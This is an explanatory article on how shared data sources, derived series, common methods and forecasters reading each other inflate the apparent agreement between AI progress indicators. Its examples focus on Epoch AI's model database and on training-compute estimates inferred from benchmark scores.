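# Shared sources behind AI forecasting indicators

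## Why agreement between indicators counts, and when it does not

Researchers, companies and governments judge progress in artificial intelligence by indicators, which are measurements tracked over time, such as the size of training runs or models' test scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Benchmark scores usually give the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. The time horizon, a measure from the research group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Chip sales are a measure of how much new computing capacity is reaching the market, and analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Investment covers what companies spend on data centres, chips and staff.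 Expert timelines are the dates by which researchers or forecasters expect some milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

No single indicator is reliable enough to base a forecast on. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what five kinds of expert expect, found none of the forecasts especially reliable. The AI Futures Model, a quantitative forecast, used the time horizon to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. But according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The modellers therefore looked for other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers.

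People usually want convergence, meaning several indicators pointing to the same conclusion, because the indicators' separate mistakes tend to cancel. If a compute estimate is too high because somebody guessed wrong about the hardware, there is no particular reason for a benchmark score to be too high as well. There is a lot of evidence outside AI that combining forecasts helps. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and called the results "virtually unanimous": combining forecasts makes them more accurate, and a simple average often does as well as more complex methods.

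Errors in different indicators cancel out only if the errors differ. When two or more indicators draw on the same source, such as a dataset, an organisation or a company's disclosure, an error in that source enters all of them. This is shared-source dependence, and the size of its effect can be worked out with simple algebra.

### Shared error and own error

Suppose n indicators all estimate the same quantity θ, for instance the logarithm of a model's training compute. Write each one as the truth plus two errors:

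xᵢ = θ + c + eᵢ

Here c is the shared error, the same for every indicator, and eᵢ is the own error of indicator i. Assume that all the errors average zero over many repetitions and that none of them has any connection with the others. The shared error has variance σ_c² and each own error has variance σ_e². The average of the indicators is then

x̄ = θ + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

The shared error passes into the average whole. The own errors partly cancel: their sum has variance nσ_e², and division by n turns this into σ_e²/n. So

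Var(x̄) = σ_c² + σ_e²/n

Adding indicators shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance of the average never falls below σ_c².

Economists have used this decomposition for years on surveys of professional forecasters. In *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) added a term for each forecaster's bias and proved that, as the number of forecasters and years grows, the typical error of the average forecast converges on the standard deviation of the common part of their errors. The same algebra applies when the common part is a mistake in a dataset, although in their setting it consists of unforeseeable shocks to the economy.

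### What the scatter leaves out

People who compare several estimates usually judge the uncertainty by how far apart the estimates lie. Take the difference between any two indicators:

x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂

The truth and the shared error both cancel in this difference. Every measure of scatter depends only on such differences, so the sample variance s² has an expected value of σ_e² however large c is, and the textbook standard error s/√n captures only the second term of the formula above. An interval based on scatter therefore omits the shared error. Adding indicators makes the interval more misleading, because it narrows around a value that is still wrong by c.

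Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, express total forecast uncertainty as the disagreement among forecasters plus the perceived variability of future shocks common to all of them. How well disagreement measures uncertainty therefore depends on how stable the period is and how far ahead the forecasters look. AGI timelines often extend many years ahead in a fast-changing field, so disagreement among them is probably a poor guide to total uncertainty.

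There is some dispute about the correct variance. Lahiri and colleagues argue that a policy maker with a pool of forecasts should use the uncertainty of a typical forecaster picked at random, σ_c² + σ_e², without dividing σ_e² by n. That seems too strict for indicators that measure a present quantity, because averaging reduces each indicator's own error. It is more reasonable for long-range forecasts, where disagreement partly reflects doubt about which model of the world is right.

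### The effective number of sources

Let σ² = σ_c² + σ_e² be the total error variance of one indicator. The correlation between the errors of any two indicators is then ρ = σ_c²/σ², the shared fraction, and the variance of the average becomes

Var(x̄) = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

Independent sources of the same quality would give σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of sources, the number of independent ones that would carry as much information:

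n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and stops.

If five estimates of a model's training compute each have a standard error of 0.20 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of about 1.6), and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.6, the effective number of estimates is 5/3.4, or 1.47. The standard error of their average is then 0.20/√1.47 = 0.165. An analyst who assumed independence would report 0.20/√5 = 0.089. An analyst who relied on the scatter among the estimates would report an even smaller figure, 0.126/√5 = 0.057, because the scatter reflects only the errors the estimates don't share, which have a standard deviation of 0.126. The correct 95% interval extends a factor of 2.1 either way, while the interval based on the scatter extends only a factor of 1.3 and would contain the true value about half the time.

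The effective number for other cases:

| Correlation between errors | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | 20 indicators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

As the correlation between indicators rises from zero, the evidence their agreement provides falls fastest at first. With twenty indicators, a correlation (ρ) of only 0.2 removes almost four-fifths of the apparent evidence. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, noted that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. This is a problem because ρ is seldom easy to estimate from data.

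*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats the general case. Clemen and Winkler modeled the sources' errors with a joint distribution, with special attention to the normal case, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also derived remarkably low upper bounds on the precision that any number of such sources can reach. The value of each additional source can drop quickly, and the total can level off well below the value of perfect information.

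Results from practice seem consistent with this. Clemen's 1989 review describes a study of US national output forecasts in which one econometric forecast was worth having for the current quarter, but a second was not. In another study in the review, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasts. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, suggests that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones. The formula gives that result when ρ is between about 0.26 and 0.44.

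Anyone who knows ρ can correct the scatter-based interval. Since s² estimates σ²(1 − ρ), the standard error s/√n must be multiplied by √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. In the example this factor is 2.9, which corrects the standard error from 0.057 to 0.165. The factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, so indicators that are nearly copies of one another can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong by any amount. Magnus and Vasnev (2021), in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, found the same behaviour when combining three or more forecasts. They used it to explain why central bank forecasts so often look more precise than they are, with the Bank of Japan as their example. In most cases they needed a correlation above 0.7 to get reasonable confidence bands. Gaba, Popescu and Chen, in *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts*, derived a similar widening factor and applied it to a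 seller who must order stock before knowing demand. Gaba reports that allowing for correlation raised the seller's expected profit, in some cases by more than 20%.

A simple average of correlated forecasts may be sensible even when people's confidence in it is unjustified. Several studies in Clemen's review concluded that forecasters do better to ignore correlations when they choose the weights for a combined forecast, because estimates of the correlations are so noisy. That advice concerns only the central estimate. When the forecasts have equal variances and equal correlations, equal weights are best whatever ρ is, and ρ affects only the width of the interval.

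The simple formula also has limits. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little, and shows that Clemen and Winkler's general formula gives bizarre results when the errors become almost perfectly dependent. For example, if two sources have standard errors of 0.20 and 0.30 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the mathematically optimal combination puts a weight of 2.73 on the better source and −1.73 on the worse one. Its standard error is 0.08, far lower than that of either source alone. This can happen because one error is almost exactly one and a half times the other, so the gap between the two readings reveals the shared error and the combination subtracts it. Getting this benefit would require knowing the correlation to two decimal places, which nobody does in practice, so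 the equal-weight version is safer.

### Overlapping information

So far the shared error has been a single lump. Often the overlap is partial: two estimates rest on some of the same observations and some different ones. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, solved a simple case. Two investigators sample from the same population, one taking n₁ observations and the other n₂. They have m observations in common but cannot tell which, and each reports only an average. Together the two averages are worth a single sample of size

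N = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ − 2m)/(n₁n₂ − m²)

Suppose two investigators average samples of 30 and 40 observations, with 10 observations in both. There are 60 distinct observations, not 70, and the two averages together are only as informative as 54.5, because nobody can pick out the duplicates and remove them. The other 5.5 are in effect lost to poor provenance, meaning a poor record of where the numbers came from and what people did to them. The best weights for combining the averages are proportional to the number of observations unique to each investigator, 20 and 30, rather than to the sample sizes.

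Clemen (1987), under the same title, extended the problem from samples to experts. A decision maker hears from several people whose opinions depend on one another because they share information, and has to combine those opinions into a single probability distribution. Clemen worked through both continuous quantities with normal errors and yes-or-no observations, and found that the dependence affected the final distribution in some surprising ways. The extension matters for AI forecasting because two forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence can supply much less than two forecasts' worth of information, even if they are equally skilled and never speak to each other.

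### The same problem in probabilities

Many forecasting questions are about whether a hypothesis is true, and Bayes' rule is the natural tool for them. Under this rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds that an AI milestone will arrive by a certain date are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and three indicators each favour that hypothesis by 3 to 1. If the indicators are independent given the hypothesis, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 to 4, or 87%. If all three are copies of one indicator, the factor of 3 applies only once and the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. Treating the copies as independent would therefore roughly double the estimated probability.

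Real cases mostly fall in between. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends both predict a storm. The prior probability is 50%, a weather report is right 80% of the time, and the friends sometimes pass it on wrongly. One friend's prediction raises the probability to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if they saw a different report, but only to 76% if they saw the same one. The repeated report still helps a little because it makes an error by the first friend less likely. But the probability cannot exceed 80%, the reliability of the report itself, however many friends relay the same report. This ceiling corresponds to the floor σ_c² in the variance formula.

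Dependence does not always weaken evidence. Pilditch and colleagues discuss an older finding that when the quality of measuring devices is unknown, several matching results from one device raise confidence that it works, and this can outweigh the benefit of trying another. They also report that people in experiments fail to see how redundant sources are when they share evidence, though they seem to judge the effect of a shared background better.

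### Shared error and common cause

Indicators of AI progress can correlate because something real moves them together. More training compute may produce better models, which then score higher on benchmarks and complete longer tasks. Compute would then be a common cause of changes in several indicators. In the notation above, a common cause changes θ, while a shared error is c. If compute and scores both rise because developers built bigger clusters, the correlation is not a defect, because each indicator correctly measures part of what happened.

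One way to tell a shared error from a common cause is to imagine correcting the source. Suppose a database lists a model's training compute at ten times its true value. Fixing the entry would change every figure calculated from it without making any model less capable. Two indicators share an error if correcting a record would move both, and they have a common cause if only a change in the world would do so.

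Only the correlation between forecasts' errors reduces the effective number, so the formula for n_eff should use that correlation rather than the one between two raw series. Gaba mentions earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. Good forecasts of the same sales ought to correlate, since they all follow the sales. The correlation between their errors may be higher or lower than 0.6.

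Trends with a common cause can still mislead people who extrapolate from them. If growth in compute drives three trends, a slowdown in that growth would slow all three at once, and forecasts based on them would err in the same direction. Even if the three series measure the present independently and well, extrapolating all three may give little more evidence about the future than extrapolating one.

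### Four routes to dependence

Indicators can come to share an error in at least four ways, and AI forecasting has cases to examine for each, from databases of models to published timelines. Pilditch and colleagues similarly distinguish sources that share evidence, share a background or confer with one another, and point out that all of these can produce the same pattern of correlation. Correlation alone therefore does not show how the indicators came to share an error.

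The simplest kind of shared source is a common dataset. If two reports on training compute take their figures from the same table, a wrong entry appears in both. When the overlap is only partial, Zeckhauser's calculation gives an idea of how much less the agreement counts.

A derived series is an indicator calculated from another indicator, such as a training cost calculated by multiplying training compute by a price per operation. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the cost is the error in the compute plus the error in the price. If those two errors are independent and have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.10, the errors in cost and compute have a correlation of 0.89. The cost figure adds no evidence about compute, since it contains only the compute estimate and somebody's view of prices. An accountant's figure for what the company actually paid would add evidence, because it would not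 be calculated from the compute estimate.

Forecasts that use the same method can share an error even when their data are separate. For example, two teams may collect different benchmarks and both fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance. If the true trend bends, both will miss the bend. New data will not help much, but a different method might.

Finally, forecasters read one another's forecasts. In some ways this is the worst of the four problems, because it reduces the scatter without reducing the error. Suppose the five estimates in the earlier example came from five people who saw each other's numbers and then each moved halfway towards the group average. The average and its true standard error of 0.165 would stay the same, but the standard error calculated from the scatter would fall from 0.057 to 0.028. This problem is also the hardest to correct for. Pilditch and colleagues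 consider a third friend, Danny, who has heard both storm predictions and passes on only a conclusion. Their standard tool, a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached), cannot calculate how much to discount Danny's report for any overlap between the first two friends. The analyst has to choose the discount beforehand and enter it by hand.

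## One model database behind several reports

A common dataset is the easiest of these problems to trace, because publications usually name their data sources. Many publications on AI progress rely on a free database of AI models maintained by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In late November 2026, the database listed 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI had marked 1,128 as notable. It included a training compute figure for 1,429 of all the models listed, or 38%. Other fields cover the developer, country, training hardware, training dataset size and number of parameters (the values a model learns during training).

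### How models get into the database

Epoch's employees and collaborators collect the data, and Owen and Rahman, in *Acknowledgements*, name 32 of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others that they find themselves. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

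- its paper has over 5,000 citations
- its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- over a million people use it each month
- it was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually according to a recognised benchmark
- it has an equivalent historical significance
- Epoch's staff consider it at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria

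Several of these require judgement. For example, Epoch's staff can call a model state of the art without a benchmark result, as they did with the weather model GraphCast.

Two of the numerical criteria also make it harder for recent models to qualify. A paper usually needs years to collect 5,000 citations. The cost threshold rises with the price of the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts that price at about $500 million in computing resources, which would make the threshold $5 million. A model that cost $3 million would then have to qualify some other way.

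The criteria have changed too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older document, set the citation threshold at 1,000, and the *AI Models* page still gives that number. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't list the change, so it is hard to tell which threshold applies to each published count.

### Where the data reappear

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Epoch is the named source for 18 of the 21 figures in the parts of chapter 1 on notable models and on compute and infrastructure. The model data come from a snapshot dated 12 February 2026.

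The three exceptions all concern training data. Qin and colleagues supplied results for models trained on synthetic data, Artificial Analysis and the Allen Institute for AI supplied mathematics scores, and the firm Graphite estimated how much new online content AI had generated. The next part of the chapter uses data from Cloudscene for a map of data centres and a ranking of countries by how many they have.

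Fifteen of the 18 figures depend on the model database. Fourteen of these chart the models themselves, and one charts the chips that developers trained them on. The other three figures use Epoch's separate data on chip performance and chip sales, so a wrong entry for one model could not affect them, although all 18 depend on Epoch's methods and judgement. Epoch also cross-references each model's training hardware with its catalogue of chips, so a wrong specification in the catalogue could affect the estimates for every model trained on that chip.

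Source labels probably understate how widely Epoch's data are used. The chapter's chart of carbon emissions from training cites the AI Index itself and an academic paper, but the introduction to that part of the chapter lists Epoch's model-level data among its inputs.

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, also depends on Epoch's data. Its *Notable AI models* plots training compute, parameters and training data, all sourced from Epoch as of 26 November 2026. Epoch also supplied the data for *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023). Some of the site's other AI charts have different sources. The site's *GPU price performance* lists charts of private investment based on data from CSET, a research centre, and NetBase Quid, a data company. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative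 AI* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) uses Microsoft's figures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a wider mix of sources. Epoch is the source for four of its six charts on capabilities, compute and revenue. These four show benchmark scores, training compute, AI companies' revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch estimates from many benchmarks. Muennighoff and colleagues supplied the chart of how extra computation at the time of use improves a model's answers, and METR supplied the chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Only the training compute chart draws on the model database.

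Bengio and colleagues write that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives the same rate for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four to six. This agreement adds almost no evidence, because the chart accompanying Bengio and colleagues' claim is Epoch's. These three publications therefore count as roughly one source on trends in training compute.

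### Did developers release fewer notable models?

The 2026 AI Index shows 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, an apparent decline of a fifth in two years. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in 2025 in every major region.

Earlier editions make the decline look much less certain. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 51 notable models from industry and 15 from academia in 2023, and HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024) adds 21 that the two produced together, for a total of 87. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used a snapshot of 17 March 2025. The counts changed as follows:

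| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 87 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

The 2025 edition showed a 42% fall in the number of notable models between 2023 and 2024. The edition a year later showed a fall of only 18% between the same two years, because Epoch had since raised its count for 2024 by 37 models.

A fairer comparison counts each year's models after Epoch has had about the same time to find them. The first counts were 87 for 2023, 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2025 count was well above the 2024 count, even though the 2026 snapshot was taken about a month earlier in the year. The second counts were 105 for 2023 and 98 for 2024, a fall of 7%. The number of models may have declined slightly after 2023, but these counts are not good evidence that the decline continued in 2025.

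The national figures show the same problem. The 2025 edition lists 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. The 2026 edition lists 50 and 30 for 2025. A reader comparing the two editions would conclude that American output rose by a quarter and Chinese output doubled, but the 2026 edition reports that output fell in both countries.

### How a delay turns into a trend

Epoch's published count for a year includes only the models meeting the criteria that it had found and marked by the date of the snapshot. If the same number of models met the criteria in 2023 and 2025, the count would fall from 119 to 95 if the share Epoch had found and marked for 2025 was 80% of the share for 2023. That is quite plausible, since the first count for 2024 was only 62% of the count a year later.

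Every publication that downloads the data at about the same time gets the same k. The AI Index, Our World in Data and anyone who copies from them would show the same dip, however carefully they drew their charts. The dip is a shared error by the test of correcting the source, because all the charts change when Epoch adds the missing models, even though developers have released nothing new.

Reports that reuse the data also sometimes leave out the original caveats. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs and the growing complexity of AI might explain the fall in notable models in 2024, and also warned that Epoch may overlook models from countries that get less coverage. *2024 in AI globally*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reported a "significant decrease" in notable models and repeated the explanations but not the warning about coverage. In contrast, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*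 (2025), by the investment firm BOND, reprinted a chart from the AI Index together with the warnings about manual curation and the slow recognition of academic work.

Epoch AI says it aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Its *Database updates* explains that staff also add older models they have newly identified as notable, and often fill in compute estimates later. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and worse for specialised fields such as audio generation.

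A change in curation would be harder to spot than a delay because later additions would not undo it. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it would prioritize the frontier, with "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This seems a sensible use of limited staff time, and it should improve the data on the largest training runs. But it could lower the count of notable models for 2026 and later years even if developers release as many as before. The new priority also makes the final count for 2025 hard to predict. If that count grew in its first year by as much as those for 2023 and 2024 did, it would reach between 115 and 153, but a narrower search could keep it well below that range.

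The criteria appear to have already altered the historical record. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the AI Index's counts fell for every year from 2016 to 2020, and the total for those years fell from 285 models to 259. The count for 2018 alone dropped from 51 to 37. According to both editions, Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, but additions cannot lower a count. A stricter citation threshold could, because many papers from those years have had time to pass 1,000 citations but not 5,000. Corrected dates or missing data on how developers released a model might also account for some of the drop. The revisions make the trend much steeper, with notable models per year roughly doubling between 2018 and 2023 in the 2025 edition but more than tripling in the 2026 edition.

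Missing models affect some of the database's indicators more than others. Growth in frontier compute depends on a few very large models, which Epoch is unlikely to miss for long. Total counts, national totals and the split between industry and academia depend much more on how many smaller models Epoch finds. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that Epoch had identified no notable academic models for 2024, but cautioned that this did not mean there were none.

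### The case for sharing one database

The AI Index and the others can reasonably keep using Epoch's data. Anyone can download the database, which Epoch updates daily, and reuse it under an open licence. Many entries have notes on how Epoch reached a number, and each compute estimate should have a confidence label. Epoch expects "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 30. Epoch also provides an address for reporting mistakes.

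Epoch's entry for Llama 2-70B, a language model from Meta, estimates training compute in two ways. The first multiplies the 1,720,320 hours of chip time Meta reported by the chips' speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second multiplies six operations per parameter per token by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from), which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The results are within 10% of each other, and any reader can repeat the calculation. However, both methods rely on what Meta disclosed, so their agreement tests Epoch's method but not Meta's figures.

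A rival database would be expensive. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, although the model database was only one of many projects. A competitor would also be tempted to start from Epoch's free download. If it did, it would inherit the errors it was supposed to catch. Even a team that started from nothing would have to use the same papers and company announcements, so it could remove the errors that come from Epoch's choices but not those that come from the developers.

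### Collections outside Epoch

Other lists of models exist. Owen and Rahman credit more than ten as places where Epoch found models, including Stanford's foundation model ecosystem graph, Alan Thompson's models table and AI Tracker. They also credit an earlier analysis called *AI and compute*. If a model appears in both Epoch's database and one of these lists, Epoch may have copied it from the list.

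A count that differs from Epoch's can give very different results. AIhub's *2024 AI Index Report published* (2024) gives the AI Index's count of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, as 149 in 2023, more than double the number for 2022. Over the same period, the number of notable models rose by only 22% in the 2025 edition and 31% in the 2026 edition. The counts could both be right, since a foundation model need not be notable, but a forecaster's estimate of how quickly the field was growing would depend heavily on which one they used.

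There seems to be no separate training compute dataset of similar size to compare with Epoch's. The best independent check would be the developers' own figures, and Our World in Data now lets readers colour its chart by whether the developer reported a model's compute or Epoch estimated it. But according to Stanford HAI, American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. Epoch therefore has to estimate it for many of the models that matter most to forecasts, in some cases from the models' benchmark scores.

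## Training compute estimated from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch enters the figure in its database. When the developer doesn't, Epoch tries to estimate it from the hardware, or from the size of the model and its training data. If those details are missing too, Epoch can infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. The compute estimate then depends on the scores, although forecasters usually treat the two as separate indicators.

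### The three methods

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that took the equivalent of 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Developers rarely publish utilisation, and Epoch AI has a figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models. For the others, it relies on comparable models, where 30–50% is typical.

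Counting operations avoids that guess, so Epoch AI prefers it when the details are available. For a language model, the count is about six operations per parameter per token, as in the Llama 2 entry described earlier. But the inputs can still be guesses. For GLM-4, a Chinese model, Epoch multiplied the ten trillion tokens disclosed by the developer by 200 billion parameters, a speculative figure without a source. In its notes, Epoch rates the result as accurate to within a factor of ten. Yet in a list of the largest models, Epoch gave the same estimate for an earlier version of GLM-4 and labelled it "high-precision".

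The benchmark method has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Take a model with unknown compute and read off each curve the compute that matches its score.
4. Use the median of these readings, together with anything known about the developer's resources.

Epoch AI tested this method on models with known training compute by hiding the compute and estimating it from their benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is useful accuracy for a quantity that varies over many orders of magnitude. However, the method is meant for models whose developers disclose little, and the test models came from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, whose developers disclose a lot.

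Five of the seven estimates in that test were also too high. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Better algorithms probably explain some of this. A newer model can get a higher score from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute it used. To limit this problem, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use a lot of additional computation when they answer.

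### Which models have these estimates

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and gave compute estimates for 25 of them. Seven of the estimates appear to come mainly from benchmark scores: those for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch combined scores with information about hardware. So scores helped determine nine of the 25 estimates, or 36%.

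Benchmark scores also indirectly influenced some of the other estimates. Epoch arrived at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 partly by starting from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adjusting upwards. For most of the eight models without a numerical estimate, it judged from their performance and their developers' hardware that they belonged on the list. The share of estimates based on scores has probably fallen since, because most leading models are now reasoning models. Without benchmark scores, many models would have no compute estimate.

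Epoch AI records how it estimated each model's compute in a separate database field, so anyone who copies only the compute column loses that information. Its two other labels show only how uncertain an estimate is. The "low-precision" label in the list covers both Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimated from scores, and GPT-4, which it estimated from hardware. On its interactive graph, Epoch marks speculative estimates with a question mark, whether they rest on scores, leaks or partial hardware details.

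Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index explains the benchmark method in a footnote, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the labelled models in its chart of American and Chinese training compute. Elsewhere in the chapter, it states that training compute "can be estimated independently", unlike parameter counts, which developers have stopped reporting. The estimates are independent in that Epoch doesn't need the developer to announce a compute figure, but for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet they depend on benchmark scores.

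Epoch AI excludes training compute estimates based on benchmark scores from some of its analyses, depending on the question. It says analysts should exclude them from any study of how scores relate to compute. It follows this rule in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, which found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. In the data for that analysis, the compute column is blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. As a result of the exclusions, many of the best models are missing from the trend.

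In a comparison of Chinese and other models, by contrast, Epoch AI added 11 training compute estimates based on benchmark scores, among them those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reasoned that leaving out such important models would make the trend worse, and found that adding them hardly changed the results. Compute had grown 4.8-fold a year outside China and 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021. Using the estimates seems reasonable here, since the analysis relates compute to dates, not to scores. Comparing such a growth rate with growth in capabilities would be a problem, though, because some of the compute estimates come from scores.

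### A better fit without new data

A small example shows what happens if an analyst ignores Epoch's rule. Suppose 20 models have known compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The analyst fits a straight line to their scores and finds that scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The models typically lie about 8 points from the line. The usual measure of this distance is the residual standard error,

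s = √(RSS/(n − 2))

where RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the line and n is the number of models.

Another ten models have scores but no published compute. The analyst uses the line to estimate each model's compute as x = (y − a)/b, where y is the model's score, a is the line's intercept and b is its slope. The analyst then adds the ten models to the dataset and refits the line.

All ten new points lie exactly on the old line, so they add nothing to its RSS. The old line already minimizes the RSS on the original 20 points, so it is still the best fit, with the same RSS. But the formula for the residual standard error now divides the RSS by 28 instead of 18, so the error falls by about 20%, to √(18/28) of its old value, even though the new points add no information.

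Other statistics improve even more. The table assumes that the ten readings are spread evenly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP:

| | 20 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (points per tenfold increase in compute) | 12 | 12 |
| Residual standard error (points) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Standard error of the slope (points) | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Share of variation in scores that the line explains | 48% | 75% |

The analyst would now be much more confident that compute predicts scores, including above 10²⁵ FLOP, where there isn't a single real observation.

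Epoch's actual estimates would produce a weaker version of this effect, because they are medians across several benchmarks and so lie near each curve, not exactly on it. Testing the relationship on a benchmark that Epoch didn't use would help only somewhat, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

The method can also hide algorithmic progress. Suppose that each year developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive. Scores then rise as if compute had grown twelvefold. An analyst who still estimates compute from an old curve will conclude that it grew twelvefold and that algorithms didn't improve.

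### Training cost and power

Epoch AI gives a training cost for 225 models, based on the energy they used and a share of the hardware's purchase price. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) describes the underlying method as a conversion from FLOP to dollars. Applying this method to compute estimated from benchmark scores would turn a high score into a high compute estimate, and then into a high cost estimate. A chart of the results would appear to confirm that better models cost more to train.

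Researchers sometimes estimate compute from cost instead. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by dividing a reported cost of about €20 million by €1.90 per chip-hour and assuming 30% utilisation. Whitfill and colleagues similarly converted OpenAI's research spending into FLOP. Calculating a cost from either estimate would only reproduce the spending figure it was based on.

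However, a cost reported by the developer can be a real check on a compute estimate. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the Mistral assumptions, this compute would cost about €64 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The figures match only loosely, but they give the estimate some support because Amodei presumably knew what the company had spent.

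Errors in benchmark scores affect power estimates less. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power each one draws, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by a factor for cooling and other overheads, which was 1.08 in 2025. For 10,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each, this gives 13.8 megawatts. If those chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware method would estimate training compute at 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If there were actually 5,000 chips, both estimates would be double the correct values.

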